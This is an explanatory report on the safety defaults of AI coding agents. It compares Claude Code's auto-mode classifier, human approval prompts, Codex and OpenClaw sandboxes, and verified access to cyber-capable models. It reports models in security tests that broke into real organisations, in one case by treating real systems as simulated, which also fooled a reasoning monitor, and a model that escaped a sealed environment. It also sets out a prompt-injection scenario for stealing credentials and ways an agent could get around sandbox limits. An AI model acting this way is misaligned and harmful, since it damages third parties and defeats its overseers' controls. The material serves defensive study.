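Auto mode first appeared as an opt-in preview for Team customers, who needed their administrator's approval, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. It also stopped charging those customers for the classifier's extra computation. Auto mode remained opt-in for Enterprise customers, and for people who use Claude through its programming interface or a cloud provider, so that administrators could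 review the change.

That exception has since ended. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recorded auto mode as the starting mode on three plans on 26 August and on every plan by 12 November. According to Anthropic's documentation, the change came with version 2.1.283 and covers interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Enterprise customers now start in auto mode by default, though an administrator can turn it off for the whole organisation. Organisations with the settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start with manual approval. Automated runs with no person present also start with manual approval, and Claude Code refuses any action in them that would have needed approval.

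The company is also extending auto mode beyond Claude Code. On 22 October it said that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organisations switched.

Like many changes of default, this one did not reach everyone. People who had chosen a different starting mode kept it, although Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch. They included people who had turned the checks off, who stood to gain the most from auto mode but still had to choose it. Users who had never changed the setting moved to auto mode automatically, including careful users who liked the prompts. They see a notice, but to keep the old protection they have to switch back, which takes a keystroke.

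### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

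The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, which blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had stopped.

Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands and the testers stopped only six of those, so 110 got past both. If the testers had been as likely to stop these commands as the ones auto mode caught, they would have stopped about 16. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a person would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw just a few prompts a day might do better, though, because the testers paid less attention as they saw more prompts.

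Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands, and after 50 or more prompts they stopped about 5%. Vance's students also grew less careful with repetition, but they started from a much higher level and knew which permissions to refuse, whereas the testers had not been told to look out for anything. Habituation can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but the testers were already missing about 83% of the dangerous commands early on.

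### Ten dangerous actions in ten thousand

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and something or somebody reviews every one. The table applies the measured rates to this case:

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (checks off) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Person, average rate in the tester study | 1.4 | 8.6 | unknown |
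| Person, after 50 or more prompts | 0.5 | 9.5 | unknown |
| Auto mode, rate in the tester study | 8.9 | 1.1 | 40 |
| Auto mode, miss rate of March 2026 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |

The 40 false alarms are 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions. Auto mode would block about 49 actions in all, more than four fifths of them by mistake, even though the check is rarely wrong about any one action. If only one of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, there would still be 40 false alarms. The agent can usually work around a false alarm, whereas a person approving every action by hand would have to answer 10,000 prompts.

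These rates come from different tests, so the table is only a rough guide. The 89% applies to commands chosen because they were clearly dangerous. The 0.4% comes from 10,000 actions in Anthropic employees' daily work in March 2026, when an older model did the checking. The rate of one dangerous action in a thousand is an assumption, because nobody knows the real rate in ordinary use.

The table also shows that manual approval would be safer only if the user stopped about nine in ten dangerous actions, and kept doing so through thousands of harmless prompts. A user who does this loses protection by switching to auto mode. In March, Anthropic described the 17% miss rate as "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

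### Is the comparison fair?

Anthropic designed the check, commissioned the study and published the result. It also has a commercial interest in agents that work longer without stopping. In the same announcement, it says auto mode users at companies submit about 25% more code changes. None of this makes the figures wrong, but no outside group has repeated the experiment.

The testers were also working on someone else's code, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. A developer who knows a project may notice a command that doesn't belong there, and has more reason to care. In one laboratory study of browser warnings that Akhawe and Felt cite, many participants said that the setting had influenced them to click through. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Real developers would have to be more than six times as good as the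 testers to match auto mode, so these differences probably account for only part of the gap.

The test may have been easier for the classifier than real work is. Its 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses among 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. People have an advantage here because they know what they meant, but the testers had less of that advantage because the task wasn't their own.

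Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Another AI model graded the harm. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is closer to the outcome that matters, but users chose their own mode, and people may use manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. If they flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode will look safer than it is.

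In another test, run by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off. The test is therefore good evidence that the models resisted these attacks, but it provides little evidence of what auto mode added.

Human reviewers make different mistakes from one another, while everyone in auto mode relies on much the same check. As with React's shared framework, one error can affect thousands of projects at once, but Anthropic can also correct it for everybody, whereas no update could make tired users more attentive. After the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier in a two-week trial, Anthropic strengthened it, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were deliberately difficult,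 so neither figure applies to ordinary use.

### What independent studies found

Independent research supports Anthropic's claim about people better than its claim about the check. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of the developers they surveyed often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This was most common for letting the agent use the internet or connected services (36%) and least common for access to passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

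Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often did so, compared with 43% of those who didn't. This difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavier users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Warnings about the danger of agents therefore seem unlikely to stop developers from approving actions without close review.

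For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved them by default. One third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of being faster.

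About 77% of these people said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges. If they do what they say, they should catch dangerous commands more often than the testers did. But both surveys rely on self-reports, and it is hard to reconcile nearly half of a group saying they read carefully with the 13.6% in the experiment. People may overestimate how carefully they read, or read a command carefully and still not understand it.

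Approval prompts often give users too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompt hadn't told them enough; some reports fell into both groups. A prompt to run a script, for example, may give only the script's name. The reports cover only accidents that people chose to report, so they can't show how often prompts prevent damage.

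A clearer display may not be enough either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. With a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the paper reports no meaningful gain in accuracy.

The closest independent comparison of people and automated review had a less one-sided result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. People asked to approve each action stopped about 60% of these, while automated review by a model stopped about 54%. The groups were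 too small to show that either was better.

Yan's participants faced an easier task than Claude Code's users. They saw only 18 requests, in plain language, and more than a third deserved a refusal. They had also just practised on examples. The model that reviewed the actions was not Anthropic's classifier, so its 54% doesn't measure how often auto mode works. But the experiment suggests that people can review requests reasonably well when there are few, they are easy to understand and a fair number are worth refusing, and prompts for every edit and command meet none of those conditions.

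A third group in the same experiment wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the resulting requests. The group stopped only about 40% of the actions that went too far, so choosing to be asked is evidently a poor sign of how carefully someone will review a request.

Automated reviewers also have trouble judging a command by its text alone. The same command to clear out old files and rebuild a program can be harmless in one project and destroy something valuable in another. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) found that AI reviewers that saw only the text blocked both dangerous commands and their harmless counterparts. When they could see a command's observed effects, they allowed less harm and raised fewer false alarms. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction with Claude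 Code, which now checks for unsaved work before a command that would discard it and tells the classifier what it finds.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI came to much the same view of permission prompts in its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes users who turned off all restrictions or approved commands they didn't fully understand. A sizable minority of internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python". In April 2026, OpenAI added Auto-review, in which a second agent answers the requests that would otherwise go to the user.

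Codex normally works inside a sandbox and requests approval only for actions outside it. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review handled the other 720, which a person would otherwise have had to review. It approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

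This automated reviewer approved 99% of requests, an even higher share than Claude Code's users did, which shows again that an approval rate is a poor measure of review quality. In tests with invented cases of an agent going too far, it refused 90.3%, close to the 89% that Anthropic reports. The two figures come from different cases, and each company tested its own product. OpenAI also measured false alarms against requests that users had approved. This method treats those approvals as correct, although OpenAI argues in the same post that people often approve requests without understanding them.

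Resilient Cyber reports that Simon Willison, who had proposed limiting an agent's privileges while it reads untrusted material, is unconvinced by AI-based defences against prompt injection because they don't give the same answer every time. He would rather have the operating system restrict access to files and network connections. The newsletter replies that many users would otherwise run the agent with no checks, and recommends combining fixed limits with automated review.

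Codex already combines them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* keeps the same sandbox and changes only who answers requests to go beyond it. Trębacz and colleagues still warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee. It never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox, so only the sandbox itself can prevent a harmful action there.

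## What an agent can reach when it starts

Permission prompts and auto mode both depend on someone or something judging each action correctly. The alternative is to decide in advance which files, network addresses and credentials an agent can use, and have the operating system block everything else. Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that prove an identity to a service.

Such a limit applies whatever an action appears to do. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code uses a command's text to decide, before it runs, whether to allow it, while the operating system enforces the sandbox as the command runs. If a script with a harmless name tries to delete the user's photos, a reviewer who sees only the name may approve it, but the sandbox still blocks the deletion.

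### A stolen password under open and closed settings

Suppose a programmer asks an agent why a software package no longer installs, and the agent opens a web page about the error. The page contains hidden instructions to read the file that holds the programmer's cloud storage password and send its contents to a stranger's server. Suppose also that the agent tries to obey this prompt injection.

If the agent's commands have all the programmer's rights, one command can read the file containing the password and another can send it to the stranger. The agent may then fix the package, so the programmer has no reason to suspect anything.

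Closed settings can stop the theft at three points:

1. The sandbox blocks reading outside the project folder, so the agent can't open the file.
2. The agent can read the file, but the sandbox blocks connections to any server that isn't on an approved list.
3. The agent finds only a placeholder in the file. A program outside the sandbox swaps in the real password when a request goes to the cloud storage service, so the stranger would receive a useless string.

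Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs limits on both files and the network. An agent with only a network limit could change a file that the computer runs at the next login, outside the sandbox, and use it to send out a password. If only its file access were limited, the agent could still send out anything it is allowed to read, including the project's code and any passwords left in it.

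A password can still leak through a server on the approved list. Claude Code's sandbox checks the server's name but by default doesn't look inside the encrypted traffic. If the list includes a site where anyone can upload files, an attacker can use the hidden text to tell the agent to put the password there. A placeholder may not prevent this, because Claude Code inserts the real password into requests to every server on the list, including the upload site, unless the user specifies which servers should get it.

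### How three agents start

Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw start with very different limits. OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers and can instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The table shows what each agent's commands can reach by default, according to documentation from June 2026 (Codex), September (OpenClaw), and October and November (Claude Code).

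| | Claude Code | Codex, on the user's computer | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off | On | Off |
| Files it can change | Any the user can | The project folder and temporary folders | Any its account can |
| Network | Open | Off | Open |
| Saved credentials | Within reach | Apparently readable, but the network is off | Within reach |
| Who reviews actions | An automated check | The user, for actions outside the sandbox | Nobody |
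| Who can change the limits | User, administrator and, in part, the project's own settings | User or administrator | Whoever runs it |

Codex has the most restrictive defaults. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that commands can't use the network and can write only to the active workspace. Codex searches OpenAI's stored index of the web instead of opening live pages, which reduces its exposure to newly planted instructions. If a folder has no version history for undoing changes, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode. Its weak point is that it can apparently read secret files by default, since OpenAI describes making them unreadable as something users can configure.

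The cloud version of Codex goes further by removing the user's secrets before the agent starts work. It first prepares a container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers, where it can use the network and those secrets to install what the project needs. The agent then works offline unless the user allows internet access. When OpenAI added that access in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it was "off by default" (quoted in Willison, *Codex agent internet access*). Claude Code's web version also keeps sensitive credentials outside the sandbox. To upload code, the agent sends it to a separate program, which checks that the code is going to the right branch and then adds the real access token.

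On the user's own computer, Claude Code's sandbox is opt-in. Once someone turns it on, commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, and the list of approved servers starts empty. But commands can read almost the whole computer, including files with credentials, until the user blocks access to those files. In the example, the agent could read the password, and only the network limit would stop the agent from sending it elsewhere.

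The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow the permission rules instead, and the add-on programs that connect it to other services run with the user's full access. Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container or similar enclosure to put these behind one boundary.

OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes the product as a personal assistant for one trusted operator, whose commands run on the host computer without approval prompts. OpenClaw's security documentation calls this default "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". That makes sense for operators using their own machines, since they could run the same commands themselves. But a web page that the agent reads for a trusted operator can still be hostile. OpenClaw's maker knows about this problem, since it publishes advice on prompt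 injection, but the default does nothing to limit the damage.

Codex comes closest to being secure by default under the 2023 guidance from the US, Australian and other agencies. Claude Code relies on auto mode and leaves users to seek out the sandbox themselves. According to OpenClaw, companies must configure its stricter setup themselves. It supplies ready-made settings for them to copy, much like the hardening guides the agencies criticised.

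### When the sandbox can't start

On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs two other programs. If either is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, even if the user has turned the sandbox on. The same happens on native Windows, where the sandbox doesn't work. This is the opposite of a fail-safe default. An administrator can change a setting so that Claude Code won't start in these cases.

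OpenClaw's sandbox is also opt-in, but it is stricter than Claude Code's. If OpenClaw is set to run a command in the sandbox and no sandbox is available, the command fails. Its standard sandbox also has no network connection, whereas Claude Code's prompts the user about new servers.

### Who can reach the agent

An agent that accepts instructions over a network also needs protection from strangers who might send it commands. OpenClaw's open settings would let such a stranger use everything on the computer. Its gateway, the part that receives instructions, is secure by default. It accepts connections only from the same computer, and it won't listen for others unless the operator has set up a way to authenticate them.

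Setup instructions can undo such a default. A quick-start guide from E2B, a company that hosts sandboxes, includes a step that sets what a code comment calls "insecure control UI flags" on an OpenClaw gateway. The gateway still requires a secret token and runs on E2B's machines instead of the user's laptop, so the step may do little harm there. But people copy such instructions without studying each line, and anyone who reuses these elsewhere gets the weaker setting without choosing it.

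OpenClaw includes a command, `openclaw security audit`, that checks for risky settings, and a checklist for operators who want to open the gateway to other machines. Both help only people who use them. Similarly, the owners of the cameras that Mirai took over could have changed their passwords but had not.

### Fewer prompts

A command that can change only the project folder and can't connect anywhere new rarely needs anyone's approval. When Anthropic introduced the sandbox in October 2025, it reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

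The figure comes from Anthropic's own staff, and the company gave no details of how it measured the reduction. But OpenAI found a similar pattern in a sample of Codex use, where most actions stayed inside the sandbox. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions the limits stopped.

Fewer prompts are also a weaker reason to turn on Claude Code's sandbox than they were in 2025, when users who did so to avoid prompts also got a fixed limit on what the agent could reach. Auto mode now removes most prompts without the sandbox, so fewer people will probably turn it on. The two can run together. Auto mode can block a harmful change inside the project folder, which the sandbox allows, and the sandbox can block a theft that auto mode misjudges.

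### Every new tool needs an opening

Ordinary programs are written to use the whole computer, so a sandbox breaks some of them. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that checks each connection. Many tools work with the proxy once the user approves the server they connect to. Plain `ssh`, which programmers use to log in to other machines, and most database programs don't work with it, so they can't connect even to an approved server. A test that needs a database then fails even if the test and the agent's work are correct.

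Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read private documents in the home folder by default, and restricting that access takes some work. *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, which the software company makandra recommends to its programmers, starts by blocking reads of the home folder. It then reopens the current project, the folders that hold different versions of Ruby and Node.js, and other folders. A programmer who installs another tool in the home folder may have to add a line to the settings before the agent can use it.

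The same settings let sandboxed commands use every Unix socket on the computer. Programs on the same machine exchange data through these sockets, and a command can use some of them to make a program outside the sandbox act on its behalf. OpenAI puts the word "dangerously" in the name of a similar Codex setting and advises using it only in tightly controlled environments. makandra set out to tighten the sandbox but loosened this part of it, though it may well need the sockets for its work.

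Users can also exempt a command from Claude Code's sandbox. Docker, a popular tool for running software in containers, is a common candidate. An exempt command has the user's full access, so an exception for one trusted tool can let the agent get around all the limits. Anthropic warns that the agent may be able to write the file that controls what Docker does and then run Docker outside the sandbox.

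Users can create exceptions to the sandbox without realizing it. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside. The user or auto mode normally has to approve the retry, but an allow rule that matches the command approves it automatically. For example, `curl` transfers data over the network. A user who allows all commands beginning with `curl` to avoid prompts also allows Claude Code to retry them outside the sandbox. Users can turn these retries off.

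Exceptions tend to accumulate because people notice a limit that is too tight much sooner than one that is too loose, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out. Many Claude Code users have written broad allow rules, which suggests that sandbox settings will also accumulate exceptions, though rules about permission prompts are only indirect evidence.

Designers can slow this down by making exceptions narrow and temporary. When auto mode and the sandbox are both on, newer versions of Claude Code attach to each command a list of the servers it needs. The classifier reviews the command and the list together, and if it approves, the command can reach those servers only while it runs. This takes no effort from the user, but access again depends on an automated judgement, which the fixed list avoided.

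Companies can also have an administrator configure the agent's access. OpenAI says that for its internal use of Codex, administrators require the sandbox, keep lists of allowed and blocked servers, and add known development folders automatically, while Codex asks for approval to use an unfamiliar server. Programmers then have less to configure and less reason to give the agent unrestricted access.

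Claude Code lets administrators impose similar rules. Without such rules, files in a downloaded project can exempt commands from the sandbox, although those commands still go through the usual review. Until a recent version, a project's settings could also override a user's decision to forbid retrying commands outside the sandbox. A project can't turn off the file limits entirely. The sandbox stops commands inside it from editing most of Claude Code's settings files, because an agent that could edit them could give itself more access.

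### Tests with the internet left on

The companies that build AI models also make configuration mistakes. Between July and September 2026, reports emerged that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had broken into real organisations during security tests run by one contractor, Irregular. Irregular said in its statement, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, that internet access had been "unintentionally made available" in its test environments.

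In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Before releasing a model, AI companies run these tests to learn how well it can hack, so they switch off the safeguards that block attacks in the finished product. That leaves isolation from the internet as the main protection.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three organisations. One intrusion exposed several hundred rows of a company's data.

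The instructions for each test told Claude that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, it did have access, and neither company had noticed. The tests still ran even though nothing enforced the limit.

The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions either. According to a letter to Anthropic published by US Rep. Casar's office, the earliest incident then known, from April, had gone undetected for about three months. A fourth incident, which the first search had missed, came to light in August. It dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for even longer. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious.

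Meta's case became public in early August. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular denied that the incidents at Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI were a "sandbox escape". The distinction is fair, since a model doesn't have to escape a sandbox that already gives it access to outside systems, but it makes little difference to the organisations whose systems the models reached.

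Google confirmed on 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had also entered the systems of three companies during tests in May. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* describes the incidents. They happened partly because the fictional target had the same name as a real company, as had also happened in one of Anthropic's tests. According to Google, Gemini stopped each time once it recognised that the systems were real. Google hadn't considered the incidents worth disclosing because they caused the companies no harm.

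Irregular calls all of these the same issue and says it told the affected AI companies in late July. Constantin (2026) notes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the companies then disclosed their cases separately. As with the flaw in React, one mistake by a shared supplier affected everyone who relied on that supplier. In this case, outsiders took weeks to learn how far the problem extended.

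### How much was configuration

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It has since withdrawn that judgement. It later concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their task recklessly. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite clear signs that it wasn't. When researchers replayed parts of that test with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

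Anthropic still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Both conclusions can be true, because the open connection made the intrusions possible and the models' conduct determined what happened next. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Better training evidently helps, but 30% is still far too high to go without isolation.

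The assessment also allows a rough comparison between judging an agent's actions and limiting what it can reach. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents the company had studied in depth. A working network block would presumably have prevented all three. A network block also doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning, whereas one of Anthropic's other monitors, which reads that reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the reasoning that the environment was simulated.

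Isolation has limits too. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models got out of a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access for a test. ComplexDiscovery reports that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, but no escape from the sandbox and no resulting real-world harm. If a task needs the internet, a sandbox can't fully isolate the agent, so the outcome depends more on the model's behaviour and on someone watching.

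### What changed afterwards

Irregular says it has fixed all known problems on its side, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google changed its testing process together with Irregular. Anthropic, which has published the most detail, stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review, and restarted them under new rules.

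Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow these practices:

- The test environment has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model, and the access keys stay outside.
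- The tester checks this configuration before every evaluation. Before the runs begin, the tester also has the model try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- The tester confirms that the task has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target often looks for another way.
- The instructions say which systems the model may touch, and they give orders such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that there is no access.
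- A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model goes beyond its limits.

The rule about checking matters most for the incidents with Irregular, because the intended setting was already the secure one, and a default protects people only if it is in force. When Anthropic examined its internal tests, it found other sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Anthropic has also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

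People who use agents for ordinary work can run a similar check. Anthropic's documentation lists commands that a user can ask Claude to run to confirm that the sandbox is working, Codex has a command for testing its sandbox, and OpenClaw can print its current limits. But users have to think of running these checks. Claude Code and OpenClaw could show at the start of every session whether a sandbox is on, so that people who wrongly assume they have one would at least find out.

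## AI models released with restrictions on and verified access to the rest

The models that ordinary customers use have safeguards against hacking switched on, unlike the models in Irregular's security tests. The AI company lifts some of these safeguards only for people it has verified.

Anthropic offers one model under two names. According to its *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model can do. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

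Fable's extra safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse. If a user asks Fable for a program that exploits a flaw in a web server, a classifier flags the request. An older, less capable model called Opus 4.8 then answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Unlike a browser's fallback from HTTPS to HTTP, which removes protection, this one is safer because the weaker model gives an attacker less help.

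OpenAI has a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, released in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, but approved members of OpenAI's Daybreak programme can get what the company calls reduced refusals. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reported that these members also got the model first, on launch day.

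These restrictions are a default only for people who can get them lifted, and are mandatory for everyone else. Lifting them also requires someone else's approval, which makes the process closer to Google's list of reviewed exceptions for risky code than to the "Continue to site" button in Chrome.

### Who qualifies and how the companies check them

Until October 2026, Anthropic's programme for security professionals had a single level of access and did not include Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now sets out three tiers. OpenAI has had two tiers since August, when its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced them.

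| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming reported flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 people | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
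| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Much the same as Defense Access |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, use of specialised hacking models |

An independent researcher applies for Defense Access by showing Anthropic a passport or similar document and describing the work. The researcher may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

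Red Team Access takes longer to get and requires evidence of experience. A testing firm can qualify with a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A small firm with neither can show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic aims for two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

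These checks will exclude some honest professionals. Individuals can't apply for Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A security firm approved to use the model on its own systems needs separate approval to use it for clients.

Both companies also check how applicants protect their accounts, presumably because anyone who stole an approved account would get the looser safeguards too. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key, and it doesn't accept a synced passkey instead. The account then stops accepting passwords and ordinary email recovery, so someone who loses every key may lose the account permanently. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require a sign-in method that resists phishing even for Defense Access.

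An identity check can't show how someone will use a model once approved. Anthropic therefore still prohibits extortion and the mass destruction of data in every tier, and by default it keeps customers' data to check for misuse.

### New models in November

On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a model built for finding and fixing security flaws. Organisations that belong to Daybreak Red still need separate approval to use it.

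Four days later, Anthropic announced the next versions of both models in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations when it launched in September. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) describes Sol as the model for everyday use. Even so, customers need Daybreak Red to reduce refusals on either model. Daybreak Blue has no effect on them, though it does reduce refusals on the earlier GPT-6 Sol.

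OpenAI has instead loosened its rules for GPT-6 Astra. At first Blue had no effect on the model, but OpenAI now reduces refusals for Blue users whose organisation also has Red approval. It has done the same for two GPT-6.1 models. OpenAI may be starting new models under tight restrictions and relaxing them as it gains experience, though the evidence for such a policy comes from only a few models.

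### Approved users still start with the safeguards on

After OpenAI approves an organisation, an administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects before staff can use it. In the Codex app, each person must then switch on a toggle, which is off by default. Anthropic turns access on automatically for individual and Team plans, but on most other products an administrator has to assign it.

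OpenAI has also changed the default for customers' programs that don't specify a level of access. For earlier models, it applied the most permissive Daybreak tier the customer had. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, it applies the standard safeguards. The new default is fail-safe, because a programmer who forgets the setting now gets a refusal instead of looser safeguards.

The change matters most for companies that use one OpenAI account for both internal security work and products they sell. OpenAI forbids these companies from passing Daybreak access on to customers, but they could have done so by accident if they forgot a setting.

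### Safeguards a business must add itself

A shop that builds a chatbot on Fable gets Anthropic's classifiers by default and can't turn them off. The classifiers run on Anthropic's side and cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). They were not designed to stop the shop's customers from posting abuse.

The shop needs a separate tool for that. OpenAI has offered developers a free moderation service since 2022. The developer's program sends it text and gets back scores for categories such as harassment, violence and self-harm. The developer then decides what to block. The service checks nothing unless the developer writes the program to send it text.

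A description of a stabbing may be fine in a crime writer's tool and wrong in a homework app, and the provider often can't tell which it is serving. That is a reason to let businesses decide whether to use a moderation check. But an opt-in check reaches only developers who know about it and take the trouble to connect it, as was the case with HTTPS certificates in 2015. A provider could instead run the check on every answer and let businesses adjust it or turn it off.

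### What the filters cost everyone else

Every filter that runs by default uses computing power and blocks some harmless requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic measured both effects for a system aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model use it to generate training examples for two classifiers. One checked what the user typed, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it. The system raised the share of real traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

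The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), greatly reduced the computation the check needs. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to one that uses more computation. The researchers reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, or about five refusals in 10,000 requests, compared with 38 extra refusals under the 2025 system. Anthropic put the extra computation at about 1%.

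These low rates applied to filters with a narrow target. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with much broader filters, which intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests. If a session had 20 requests and each had an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, about 1% of sessions would include a refusal. Fable's early rate may therefore have been several times higher than that of the narrow filters.

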